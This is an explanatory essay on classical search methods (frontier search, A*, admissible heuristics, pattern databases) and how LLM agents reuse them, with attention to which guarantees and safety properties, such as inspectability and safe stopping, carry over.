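# What classical search methods contribute to current AI agents, and which safety properties carry over

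## The parts of a search problem and the systems that reuse them

In artificial intelligence, search is a family of methods for choosing a sequence of actions by working out beforehand where different sequences would lead. A search program starts from a description of the current situation, generates the situations that the available actions would produce, and continues from those until it reaches one that meets a stated goal. Researchers developed many of the basic techniques between 1950 and the early 1970s, for chess, logic proofs and robots. Many current AI agents (systems that choose and carry out sequences of actions) combine these techniques with neural networks, particularly language models, which are trained to predict text. Some classical methods came with mathematical guarantees, such as finding a plan whenever one exists. Whether a guarantee still holds in a current agent depends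 on which parts of the method its builders kept and what they replaced the rest with.

### A delivery task

For example, a robot has to bring a parcel to an office in a building that also has a depot and a hall. The robot starts in the hall, and the parcel is in the depot. Driving between the hall and either of the other rooms takes two minutes. A lift connects the depot and the office directly and takes five minutes. Picking the parcel up takes one minute, and so does putting it down.

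Courses such as the one at the University of Illinois divide a search problem into an initial state, actions, a transition model, a goal and a path cost. A state contains everything the planner needs to predict what actions will do. Here the planner needs only the robot's location (one of three rooms) and the parcel's location (one of the same three rooms, or aboard the robot), so there are twelve states.

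It is not always obvious what a state has to contain. In chess, two boards that look identical can allow different moves. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that besides where the pieces are, the program needs to know whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), what the last move was (which affects one kind of pawn capture), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (which affects a drawing rule).

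The robot's actions are driving, picking up and putting down. Not all of them are available in every state. For example, the robot cannot pick up a parcel in another room. The transition model is the rule, simulator or learned predictor that gives the state that follows from an action. Planning researchers write it as s′ = γ(s, a), where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the resulting state. The goal test checks whether the parcel's location is the office. Three of the twelve states pass, because the robot's position does not matter.

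A plan is a list of actions a₁, …, aₖ. Starting from the initial state s₀, the program computes s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂) and so on, and the plan solves the problem if sₖ passes the goal test. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. The lowest-cost plan here is to drive to the depot, pick up the parcel, drive back to the hall, drive to the office and put the parcel down, which takes 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 minutes. The plan that uses the lift has one fewer action but takes 9 minutes.

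Search programs rarely start with the whole problem in memory. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) describes a problem by a starting point and a successor operator, which returns a node's successors and the cost of reaching each. A node records a state and the path that reached it. In practice, the program stores the cost so far and a pointer to the previous node, and recovers the finished plan by following the pointers back from the goal.

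Applying the successor operator to a node is called expansion. Expanding the robot's starting node produces two successors, one with the robot in the depot and one with it in the office, each reached in two minutes. The starting node therefore has a branching factor of two. Its successors now make up the frontier, the set of nodes that the program has generated but not yet expanded. Expanding the depot node adds three more: the robot with the parcel aboard (3 minutes in total), the robot back in the hall (4 minutes), and the robot in the office without the parcel, via the lift (7 minutes).

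Two of those three nodes describe states the program had already reached, but a tree search treats them as new. Since the robot can drive back and forth forever, the tree is infinite, although the building has only twelve states. Such loops and undone moves are why search trees are often much larger than the state space underneath, according to the U.S. Naval Academy's *State Space Search*. A graph search records the states it has reached so that it can recognise repeats. It also has to compare costs, and here it discards the seven-minute route to the office because it already has a two-minute one.

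*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presents a planner for a mobile robot and separates an operator from its "action routine". Applying the operator during planning changes a description of the world without moving the robot, while executing the routine makes the robot act.

A plan is more reliable during execution when the environment is predictable. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, describes planning as prediction plus search and contrasts two robots. The first follows bar-code stickers on a warehouse floor to the right shelving unit. Engineers have made the warehouse so predictable that the robot only has to execute its plan. The second is a service robot fetching an object, which has to find out along the way which room the object is in, what kind of door it faces and whether it is close enough to the handle, so it must keep planning while it acts. A software agent that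 edits files or sends messages is often in the same position as the service robot.

### From chess to learned evaluators

Shannon first presented his chess paper in March 1949 and published it a year later. He noted that chess can be solved in principle by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. But with about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, there are some 10¹²⁰ variations, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead, scoring the resulting positions with a formula for material, pawn structure and mobility, and assuming that the opponent always picks the reply worst for the machine (the minimax rule). He described some of the formula's weights as rough estimates. So from the beginning, practical game search relied on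 an evaluator (something that scores a state or a plan) that its designer knew would sometimes be wrong. According to *Computer Chess and Search*, Shannon's work provided the basis for most early chess programs.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, in December 1955 (National Academies Press, *Allen Newell*). In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on symbolic logic, and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter in order. It proved 38 of them. Their best exhaustive procedure would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

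That speed came from selective rules of thumb, which did not guarantee success. The program proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had the earlier theorems in memory, but failed to prove it after the experimenters cleared them.

*Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes a program meant to separate the machinery of problem solving from any particular subject. *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, reduces a problem to a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. That description still fits systems in which a language model generates candidates and a separate checker tests them.

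By the late 1960s, mathematicians had algorithms that were guaranteed to find a shortest path, but they paid little attention to whether these were practical to run. Builders of heuristic programs used knowledge of the subject to reduce computation, but generally could not guarantee a shortest path. In 1968, Hart and colleagues combined the two approaches in A*, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide what to expand next and still returns a shortest path under stated conditions.

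STRIPS followed in 1971 and supplied a notation for actions. Each operator has a precondition, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add. The operator for pushing a box from one place to another requires the robot and the box to be at the first place. It deletes those two facts and adds that both are at the second. All other facts stay the same. An earlier system by Cordell Green had needed explicit axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the positions of other objects when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) counted this among that system's serious drawbacks in *STRIPS*, a technical note that preceded the finished program. Fikes and Nilsson later observed that research on automatic planning had kept to the simple STRIPS formulation for many years.

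Programs also began to learn the scoring formulas that designers had previously written. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, already adjusted the weights of its formula through play. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo combined tree search with a value network, a neural network trained to estimate who will win from a given position. Many systems that search over a language model's reasoning now use similar trained evaluators.

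### Three kinds of reuse

The classical arrangement is most visible in external search, where an ordinary program stores the tree and calls a model for proposals or scores. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes how the parts of a search problem map onto text. A state is typically a partial chain of reasoning, an action is the next step, and the transition adds that step to the text. In some systems, each node is instead a complete answer and each edge is a rewrite. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tree improves on ordinary step-by-step prompting, which follows one path without backtracking, by letting the system leave one path for another. For example, the code-writing system PG-TD uses a tree search that gets likely continuations from a language model and scores the finished programs by running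 them.

When the state is text and each action adds a sentence, the transition model is exact and takes no extra work to build, because the next state is the old text plus the new sentence. If the sentence describes what a robot or a website will do, the system still needs a separate model of that robot or website.

In learned search, the network carries out search-like behaviour that it acquired in training, in its written output or its internal activations, and no outside program manages the tree. For example, a network trained on written records of A* runs through mazes writes out a similar record for a new maze before giving its route. Wei and colleagues also describe systems that train a model on good solutions found by external search. Such a model may have learned to produce good solutions without doing anything like a search internally.

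In the remaining approach, a classical planner runs the search, and a language model writes one of its components before it starts. For example, the model might write a short function that estimates the minutes left in the delivery task, and the planner would call that function at every node. The rest of the planner is conventional code, so an analyst can ask quite precisely which guarantees depend on the part the model wrote.

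### What the guarantees promise, and when

Most of the theory concerns three properties. A search method is sound if every plan it returns is valid, complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if the plan it returns has the lowest possible cost. The Logic Theorist was sound but not complete, since it printed only legitimate proofs but missed an existing proof of Theorem 2.12. Under completeness, the University of Basel course also covers whether the search ends when there is no solution, which matters a good deal when an agent's computing time is billed.

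Each of these properties holds only under certain conditions. The proof for A* assumes, among other things, that every action has a cost of at least some fixed amount greater than zero. Without that minimum, a search could follow an endless series of ever shorter actions, taking one minute, then half a minute, then a quarter, whose total time never reaches that of the real plan. In the delivery task, every action takes at least a minute, so any path of more than eight actions takes longer than the eight-minute plan, and the search cannot follow such a path forever.

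Other conditions require the model to match the building. If the office door is locked and the model has no locks in it, a sound planner will return a plan that is valid in the model but fails at the door. If the hall is crowded and the drive from hall to office takes four minutes instead of the two in the model, the supposedly optimal plan takes ten minutes, and the lift would have been quicker. Completeness depends on the successor operator producing every available action. If a language model proposes only five next steps, the search never considers the others, and exhausting the tree without finding a solution shows only that there was none among the proposals. The theorems remain correct in all these cases, but their conditions are not met, so an assessment of any current system needs to check those conditions.

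Classical search has other features that bear on safety, though textbooks seldom state them as theorems. One is that its reasoning can be inspected. The program's stored tree records which options it generated, how it scored them and why it chose the hall over the lift. This record explains the choice because the program used it to choose. When a language model writes out its reasoning, a reader needs separate evidence that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

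Reversible exploration and safe stopping both depend on separating planning from execution. Nilsson and Fikes describe computing a new world model as copying the old one and changing the copy, so a bad branch wastes only time and memory. For the same reason, if a person halts the search between two expansions, the robot is still in the hall. Halting the delivery halfway through, however, may leave the robot in the lift with the parcel. An agent that explores by acting on live systems has no copy to discard, so a bad branch can do harm beyond wasted time and memory.

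A programmer can enforce constraints on a search by controlling its successor operator. If the building manager bans the lift, the programmer deletes that action and no plan can contain it. This works only if every action has to pass through the operator and the state records whatever the rule is about. For example, if the twelve states don't record meetings, the operator can't enforce a ban on entering the office during one.

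The last feature is an explicit goal. The goal test is a separate item that a person can read and replace. If someone changes "office" to "hall", the same program plans a different delivery. The goal is slightly less separate in Shannon's formula, which has no test for checkmate and instead gives the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms together. The goal is then one entry in a score. When a learned evaluator guides the search and there is no separate test, the goal may exist only in the pattern of scores that training produced, and there is no line of code defining it that a person could read or edit.

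## How a frontier keeps alternatives open

The frontier lets a search program come back to other options if its first choice leads nowhere. Most classical methods manage it with the same short loop, which the textbook section *A Generic Searching Algorithm* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Put the starting node in the frontier.
2. Remove one node from the frontier. If there are none left, report that no solution exists.
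3. If the node passes the goal test, return the path that led to it.
4. Otherwise expand the node, insert its successors into the frontier and go back to step 2.

The loop tests a node on removal instead of on insertion, which affects how long the plan takes. Suppose the delivery robot only has to reach the office with the parcel aboard. After 3 minutes it is in the depot holding the parcel. Expanding that node inserts "office, by lift" at 8 minutes, and a program that tested nodes on insertion would stop there. A program that tests on removal, and always removes the node with the lowest time, next expands the hall node at 5 minutes. That inserts the office again by a faster route, at 7 minutes.

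### Choosing which node to remove

Step 2 leaves open which node to remove, and this choice defines the search strategy.

Breadth-first search removes the node that has been in the frontier longest, so it works through all the one-action plans, then all the two-action plans, and so on. In the full delivery task, it returns the lift plan, which has the fewest actions. Uniform-cost search removes the node with the lowest cost so far and returns the quicker plan through the hall.

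Depth-first search removes the newest node, so it follows one path until it gets stuck and then backs up. If it doesn't check for repeats, it may alternate between the hall and the depot forever. Best-first search removes the node that an evaluator scores as most promising. Its greedy form uses only the estimated cost of reaching the goal, while A* adds the cost of the path so far.

Unlike the other methods, beam search discards part of the frontier. At each depth, it scores all the nodes, keeps the best k and deletes the rest.

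In course slides from the University of Washington, time is the number of nodes generated and memory is the largest number held at once. In the table, b is the branching factor, d is the depth of the solution, and m is the maximum depth of the search space, which may be infinite. C is the cost of the cheapest plan, and ε is the smallest cost of any action.

| Method | Node removed next | Worst-case time | Worst-case memory | Complete? |
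|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Oldest | b^(d+1) | b^(d+1) | Yes, if b is finite |
| Uniform-cost | Cheapest so far | b^(1+C/ε) | b^(1+C/ε) | Yes, if b is finite and ε is above zero |
| Depth-first | Newest | b^m | b × m | Only in a finite space, with a check for repeats |
| Greedy best-first | Best score | b^m | b^m | Only in a finite space, with a check for repeats |
| Beam, width k | Best k at each level | k × b × d | k × b | No |

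With a branching factor of 5, a search tree has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 nodes at depth 10 and about 12.2 million nodes down to that depth. If the goal is the last depth-10 node that breadth-first search removes from the frontier, the program will already have inserted nearly 49 million nodes at depth 11, which is why the exponent in the breadth-first formula is d + 1. Depth-first search to depth 10 never holds more than 41 nodes, made up of four untried siblings at each of the ten levels plus the current node. A beam of width 5 generates at most 230 of the 12.2 million nodes.

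Iterative deepening gets most of the benefits of breadth-first search without its high memory use. It runs depth-first search to depth 1, then starts again and goes to depth 2, and so on. The repetition adds fairly little work because most of a tree's nodes are in its last level. Here it generates about 15.3 million nodes instead of 12.2 million.

A conventional program can easily handle 12 million nodes. But if each expansion needs a call to a language model, expanding the tree's roughly 2.4 million nodes above the leaves takes four weeks at one second per call.

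### Recognising repeated states

Many of those nodes may describe the same states. The University of Puget Sound's *Graph Search Algorithm* keeps a set of the states it has expanded and drops any node whose state is already there. Uniform-cost search still finds a lowest-cost path with this change, because the lowest-cost path to any state comes off the frontier first. In the delivery task, dropping these nodes limits the search to twelve expansions. However, storing the expanded states takes memory, which can cancel the main advantage of depth-first search.

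The lookup requires the program to recognise when two states are the same, which is hard when states are text. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Starting from 4, 9, 10 and 13, one can compute 13 − 9 = 4 and then 10 − 4 = 6, or do these steps in the opposite order, and be left with 4 and 6 either way. The program counts these as one state if it stores only the remaining numbers, but as two if it stores the written steps. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) lists reliable duplicate detection for reasoning steps as an open problem.

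### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applies the loop to GPT-4, then the strongest available model. Each node holds the problem and the "thoughts" written so far. A thought is a piece of text small enough for the model to generate varied options and large enough for it to evaluate them. In the Game of 24, each thought is one equation. The program uses one prompt to generate possible next equations and another to rate whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It samples this rating three times per candidate and keeps the best five candidates at each of three levels. Yao and colleagues call this breadth-first search, but Sharon classes it as beam search because discarded candidates are never reconsidered.

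On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out its steps in a single pass. The tree search solved 45% when it kept one candidate per level and 74% when it kept five. When the single-pass method was given 100 attempts at each puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right, it solved 49% while generating a similar amount of text to the tree search. About 60% of the single passes had already gone wrong at the first equation, and the model had no other first equation to return to.

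The Game of 24 is a poor test of whether a language model should be inside the search loop, though. In *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) calculated that a puzzle has at most 4,573 states, while Tree of Thoughts makes about 60 model calls per puzzle. They had a model write the successor function and goal test as code, with a little help from a user, and then ran plain breadth-first search. The search solved all 1,361 solvable puzzles in the collection and correctly reported that the one other puzzle had no solution. The whole set took between 3.6 and 6.9 seconds, about as long as a single GPT-4 call took at the time.

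Crosswords are harder to put into code. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search on them, and the program abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 judged one of the remaining clues impossible to fill. The program solved 4 of 20 five-by-five puzzles. Some of the abandoned branches were correct, as when GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, the search reached the correct solution in four puzzles, three of which the pruned search could not solve within its 100 steps. But it filled in fewer correct words overall, so the pruning was useful even though it sometimes discarded the correct solution.

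### Best-first search on websites

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) applied frontier search to working copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites instead of text. Each node is a state of the site and the actions that led there, such as clicks and typed text. To expand a node, the program samples 20 suggested actions from the model and tries the five most common.

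GPT-4o scores each state using the task, the screenshots and the actions so far. It judges whether the task is finished (1 point), on its way (0.5) or failing (0), and the program averages 20 such judgements. The frontier is a priority queue, a list from which the program always takes the highest-scoring entry first. New nodes enter it with their parent's score, because scoring them immediately would mean more navigating back and forth across the site. The search stops when a score passes a threshold or after 20 nodes, and the agent then goes to the best state it has found.

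Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 tasks of VisualWebArena, which involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 tasks of WebArena. Larger budgets helped more. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent solved 24.5% without search, 32.0% with a budget of 5 nodes and 37.0% with 20 nodes. The scorer mattered about as much as the budget. The rate fell from 37.0% to 28.5% with one GPT-4o judgement instead of 20 judgements, and rose to 43.5% when the benchmark's own success check replaced GPT-4o.

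Koh and colleagues also ran the agent several times from start to finish and used the same scorer to pick the best run. Performance levelled off at about 30%, below what search achieved with its smallest budget. But web agents also improved without tree search. One such agent in their results table reached 45.7% on WebArena, mainly through better handling of page content and actions. *WebOperator* (2025) later reached 54.6% using GPT-4o with a more elaborate tree search.

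### What stronger models have changed

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models, so whether a frontier still helps a better model matters more than these exact percentages. Yao and colleagues saw little benefit from tree search on tasks GPT-4 did well unaided. It raised the score from 86% to 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 82% to 83% on a set of general-knowledge questions. In web experiments on VisualWebArena, search raised the success rate of the weaker Llama 3 model from 7.6% to 16.7%, a larger gain than GPT-4o's.

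Weaker models don't always gain more from search, though. In the Game of 24, search raised GPT-3.5's success rate only from 3% to 19%. A frontier seems to help most when a model can suggest the right step but doesn't reliably rank it first.

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) compares search strategies on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that mostly involves finding information on the web and in files. A GPT-4.1 agent solved 55.8% of the tasks in a single run. Choosing the best of four complete runs raised this to 63.0%. Beam search reached only 57.0%, and a more diverse tree search matched the single run. The team attributes these weaker results to the scorer, whose judgements of unfinished work were too inaccurate to guide the search. When the scorer rated each step separately instead of comparing the candidates side by side, beam search dropped to 53.9%,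 below the single run.

Koh and colleagues found the opposite, and the difference in tasks may be part of the reason. A screenshot of a shopping site often shows progress, but a half-finished investigation may give little sign of whether it will lead to the right answer.

More recent evidence favours beam search. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a theoretical advantage for it over choosing among complete answers. This and the OPPO result can both hold, because any such theorem has to assume something about how accurate the scores of partial answers are. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters, using beam search and a trained step scorer, matches one with 32 billion on three mathematics datasets. So stepwise search is still useful for getting more out of small, cheap models.

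Larger models now do much of the extra computation in their own text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now train models to reason at length instead of prompting them to. Such a model can reconsider a step within a single answer, without an outside program storing the alternatives.

### How completeness is lost

An empty frontier rules out a solution only if the successor function is complete. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) calls a successor function complete if, for every state s, it returns each available action a with the resulting state γ(s, a). The function is sound if it returns nothing else.

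A language model that proposes steps in text cannot meet the completeness condition. Sharon puts the number of possible next thoughts at roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the thought's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a thought of ten tokens, that is 10⁵⁰. Systems therefore ask the model for only a handful of proposals. Some classical planners also generate only some of a node's successors at first, but they put the node back in the frontier so they can generate the rest later. A system that takes five proposals and closes the node cannot go back for more.

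Pruning can also lose the solution, because a beam may delete a correct node that the model proposed. Randomness is another problem, because the same prompt can produce different proposals. Sharon notes that most completeness proofs assume a node always has the same successors.

Even a small chance of missing a needed action at each step compounds over a long task. Suppose a task needs 20 particular actions in order, and at each step the model's proposals include the needed one with probability 0.95, independently of the other steps. The chance that the tree contains the full solution path is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the search fails even with a perfect scorer and an unlimited budget. If the program also prunes at each step, and keeps the right node 95% of the time, the chance falls to 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. For the tree to contain the path 90% of the time without pruning,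 the model would have to propose the needed action about 99.5% of the time at every step.

Real tasks are usually more forgiving than this, because several plans may work and an agent can often make up for a missed step later. But the calculation does show why a better scorer may not be enough. Yao and colleagues tested this by mixing models in the Game of 24. The models solved 64% of puzzles when GPT-4 made the proposals and GPT-3.5 scored them, but only 31% when they swapped roles.

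Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024), in *Thought of Search*, criticise recent planning methods for abandoning soundness and completeness while making hundreds of thousands of model calls. They instead have the model write the successor function as code, as in the Game of 24. Cao and colleagues replaced the person helping the model with automatic tests. One test runs the function on 1, 1, 4 and 6 and sends the model any known successors the function missed. Most of the models they evaluated reached 100% accuracy in at least one of five trials on each of five problem types. The tests can reveal a missing action but can't prove that none is missing, so completeness still depends on someone checking the code. The approach suits problems whose rules fit in a short function, which is rarely true of a live website.

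### Following one path and trying again

Many agents keep no frontier. They follow one trajectory and start again if it fails. Suppose such an agent picks the right action 85% of the time at each of 20 steps. A single run succeeds about 4% of the time. Every new run draws fresh actions, so the chance of at least one success rises to about 38% after twelve independent runs and 91% after sixty. For the tree with the missing action, the chance of success stays at 36% however long the program searches, unless it asks for new proposals.

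Runs by the same model tend to share mistakes, so results improve more slowly with retries than you would expect from these figures. The agent also needs a way to recognise a successful run, and each retry repeats the early steps that were already right. However many runs fail, the agent can't conclude that the task is impossible.

Within a single run, the alternatives exist only in the context window, the text the model can process at one time. Any option the model doesn't write down is lost. Even a written option is one sentence among thousands, and the model may not return to it. Hariri and colleagues point out that to recover from an early misconception, the model then has to revise its own path while the mistaken text is still in its context. Koh and colleagues saw agents without search undo their own work or repeat the same steps in loops. One agent that had to add two kinds of canned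 fruit to a comparison list added the first, went back to the homepage and never found the second. With search, the same model completed the task.

A stored frontier avoids this because an ordinary program maintains the list. The program can count the untried options, sort them, show them to a person or delete one, and it keeps them all unless it is programmed to discard some. Storing the text takes far less memory than the language model itself. Producing and scoring the options takes most of the computation. Yao and colleagues estimate that their method can generate 5 to 100 times as much text as a single pass, and a search limited to 20 nodes on a website can require up to 20 times as many model calls.

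Returning to a stored option can also take a lot of work. When the state is text, the program reloads it. On a website, the browser's back button may lose the scroll position and anything typed into a form, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole site and repeated every action on the path to the node they wanted. They could do this because they ran their own copies of the sites.

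## Heuristics and what they guarantee

A program that stores its frontier still has to choose which node to expand next. A* chooses by estimating, for each node n, what the cheapest plan through that node would cost:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The cost of the cheapest path to n that the search has found so far is g(n), and the heuristic h(n) estimates the remaining cost from n to the goal. A* always removes the node with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n). If h is zero everywhere, A* becomes uniform-cost search. The example in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* is a road map, with the airline distance to the destination as h. No road can be shorter than that distance, so the estimate is never too high.

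A heuristic that never overestimates is admissible. If h*(n) is the true lowest cost from n to the goal, the condition is h(n) ≤ h*(n) at every node. This is hard to check directly, because anyone who knew h* everywhere would have no need to search. Consistency is a stricter condition, but it is easier to check because it concerns one action at a time:

h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′)

A heuristic h is consistent if no action lowers the estimate by more than the action costs. Formally, h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′) for every action that leads from a node n to a successor n′ at cost c(n, n′). A consistent heuristic that is zero at every goal is also admissible. Along any plan that reaches a goal, the estimate falls to zero, and it can't fall by more than the plan costs, so the starting estimate can't exceed the plan's cost.

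### A worked example

Suppose a search has to get from S to G. The step from S to A costs 1 and the step from A to G costs 3, so the route through A costs 4. The step from S to B costs 3 and the step from B to G costs 2, so the route through B costs 5. The heuristic h estimates the remaining cost to G, with h(A) = h(B) = 2 and h(G) = 0. These estimates are admissible because none exceeds the true remaining cost, which is 3 from A, 2 from B and 0 from G.

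Expanding S inserts A with f = 1 + 2 = 3 and B with f = 3 + 2 = 5. A* then removes and expands A, inserting G with f = 4 + 0 = 4. G now has the lowest score, so A* removes it and returns the route of cost 4. It never expands B, because B's score of 5 is a lower bound on the cost of any route through B.

Raising h(A) to 5 makes A's score 1 + 5 = 6, so A* removes B first. Expanding B inserts G with f = 5, so A* removes G next and returns the route of cost 5, with A still in the frontier. Nothing in the run looks wrong, since the plan is valid and its reported cost is correct. Someone would have to solve the problem another way to notice the lower-cost route.

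A smaller overestimate would have been harmless here. With h(A) = 3.5, A's score is 4.5, still below B's, so the search returns the optimal route. An underestimate only slows the search, while an overestimate can make it return a suboptimal plan if it is large enough to raise the better route's score above a worse one's.

### Why A* returns an optimal plan

Let C* be the cost of the cheapest plan, and suppose A* is about to return a plan that costs more, C > C*. The proof shows that this can't happen with an admissible heuristic:

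1. Take any cheapest plan. Some node n on it is in the frontier, and the search has reached n at the lowest possible cost. At first this is the start node. Whenever the search expands such a node, the next node on the plan takes its place.
2. Since h(n) ≤ h*(n), the score of n is at most g(n) + h*(n), which equals C*.
3. The heuristic is zero at the goal, so the score of the worse plan is its full cost C, which is greater than C*.
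4. A* removes the node with the lowest score, so it would have removed n before returning the worse plan.

Step 1 requires the program to put an expanded node back in the frontier if it later finds a better path to it. With a consistent heuristic this never happens, because A* has already found an optimal path to a node by the time it expands it. A graph search that drops repeated states therefore still finds the optimal plan with a consistent heuristic, but may miss it with one that is only admissible.

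### Trading cost for speed

A* can take too long on hard problems because it must expand every node that might still lead to a lower-cost plan. Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a number W ≥ 1 and expands the node with the lowest g(n) + W·h(n). This favors nodes near the goal and makes the search more depth-first. According to *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011), weighted A* often finds a plan in far less time, at a cost only slightly above optimal.

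If h is admissible, the returned plan costs at most W·C*. The same node n as before has weighted score g(n) + W·h(n), which is at most W·(g(n) + h*(n)) = W·C*. Weighted A* returns a plan only when its cost C is the lowest score in the frontier, so C ≤ W·C*.

Weighted A* usually finds plans much closer to optimal than its guarantee requires. In "Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)", Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019) ran it on 568 planning-competition problems with six admissible heuristics and weights from 1.2 to 16. With five of the heuristics, the median plan was optimal at every weight. With the sixth, it was 10% above optimal at a weight of 16. The sample includes only problems that every combination of weight and heuristic solved within the limits, so results may differ on harder problems.

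A program can also compute a tighter bound after the search. If F is the largest score of any node the search removed, then F ≤ W·C*, so C* is at least F/W. In one of Holte and colleagues' examples, W is 10, the optimal plan costs 20, and the search returns a plan of cost 22. The original bound only guarantees that the returned plan costs at most ten times the optimum. But F is 182, so no plan can cost less than 18.2, and the returned plan is at most 21% above optimal.

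Weighted A* deliberately overestimates by a factor the user picks. A similar bound holds when a heuristic overestimates by accident, but the bound's value is unknown. *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\** (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) proves that the extra cost is at most the largest overestimate along an optimal path, as long as the search can return to expanded nodes. In the worked example, this bound is 5 − 3 = 2, and the actual extra cost is 1. Calculating the bound in advance for a real problem would require the true costs along the optimal path, which is roughly what the search is trying to find.

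### Where heuristics come from

The traditional way to get an admissible heuristic is to solve a simplified version of the problem exactly. In the delivery task, suppose the robot could appear beside the parcel without driving there. It would need one minute to pick the parcel up, four to drive from the depot to the office through the hall, and one to put the parcel down. The estimate is six minutes, and the real plan takes eight. The simplification only removes work, so every real plan is still valid in the simplified problem and takes no longer there. The fastest plan for the simplified problem therefore can't take longer than the fastest real plan.

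Another kind of simplification ignores part of the state. If the planner tracks only the parcel, the delivery has two steps, picking up and putting down, and the estimate is two minutes. If it tracks both the parcel and the robot, the estimate is exact, but computing it means solving the whole problem. Tracking more of the state can therefore make the estimate more accurate, but the heuristic takes more work to prepare.

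A pattern database is a table of exact solution lengths for such a simplified problem. A Rubik's Cube has about 4.33 × 10¹⁹ states, but its eight corner pieces have only 88,179,840 arrangements, and a table of the minimum number of moves needed to solve each one takes 44 megabytes. During the search, the program looks up the current arrangement of the corners and uses that number as its estimate for the whole cube. Solving the whole cube also solves the corners, so the estimate is never too high.

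Planners often combine several tables. Taking the largest estimate is always admissible, but adding the estimates can count the same action twice. Cost partitioning avoids this by splitting each action's cost among the tables, so the sum of their estimates is still admissible. For example, a two-minute drive might count as one minute in each of two tables.

Neural networks can learn heuristics from examples, usually without any such guarantee. *Solving the Rubik's cube with deep reinforcement learning and search*, by Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues, describes DeepCubeA, a system that trains a network to estimate how many moves a scrambled cube is from being solved. DeepCubeA solved every test cube but found a shortest solution for only 60.3% of them.

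### Accurate on average

Futuhi and Sturtevant tried to train networks that don't overestimate. Their training method penalises estimates that are too high more than estimates that are too low. They compared it with standard training and with a pattern database that they had compressed to about the same size as the networks. The compressed table groups its entries and keeps only the lowest value in each group, so it stays admissible. These are their results for a table covering seven of the cube's edge pieces, whose uncompressed entries average 8.51:

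| Heuristic | Average estimate | Share of states overestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Network, standard training | 8.44 | 1.4% |
| Network, penalty for overestimating | 7.45 | 0.002% |
| Compressed table | 6.83 | 0 |

The network whose average is closest to the full table also overestimates most often. The penalty removes nearly all of the overestimates, but 0.002% of the 511 million states, or about 10,000, are still overestimated. Futuhi and Sturtevant describe their network for the corner table as fully admissible, though they report an overestimation rate of 3 in 10 million, which is about 26 states.

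Many of these errors may be harmless. The table usually underestimates the distance for the whole cube, so a value slightly above the table's can still be below the true one. Even an overestimate matters only if it keeps A* from finding an optimal path. But the proof requires the condition to hold at every node it uses, and a low error rate doesn't show which nodes have wrong values. Futuhi and Sturtevant also derive statistical bounds on the average extra cost over new problems from the same source as the training problems. The A* theorem is stronger because it covers each problem, including unusual ones.

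The scores in many language-model agents are further from meeting these conditions. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of web pages in the experiments of Koh and colleagues don't estimate remaining cost, so adding a rating to the number of clicks so far would be meaningless. Such a score may guide the search well, but it gives no bound on the cost of the result. Searching more can even make the result worse if the search finds states whose scores are too high.

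### Heuristics written by language models

A language model can also write the heuristic as a short program. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) did this once for each planning domain, a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. Their prompt contained the domain's rules in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language, the usual notation for such problems), two training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. They sent the same prompt 25 times, ran each resulting Python function on the training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. Solving new tasks required no further model calls.

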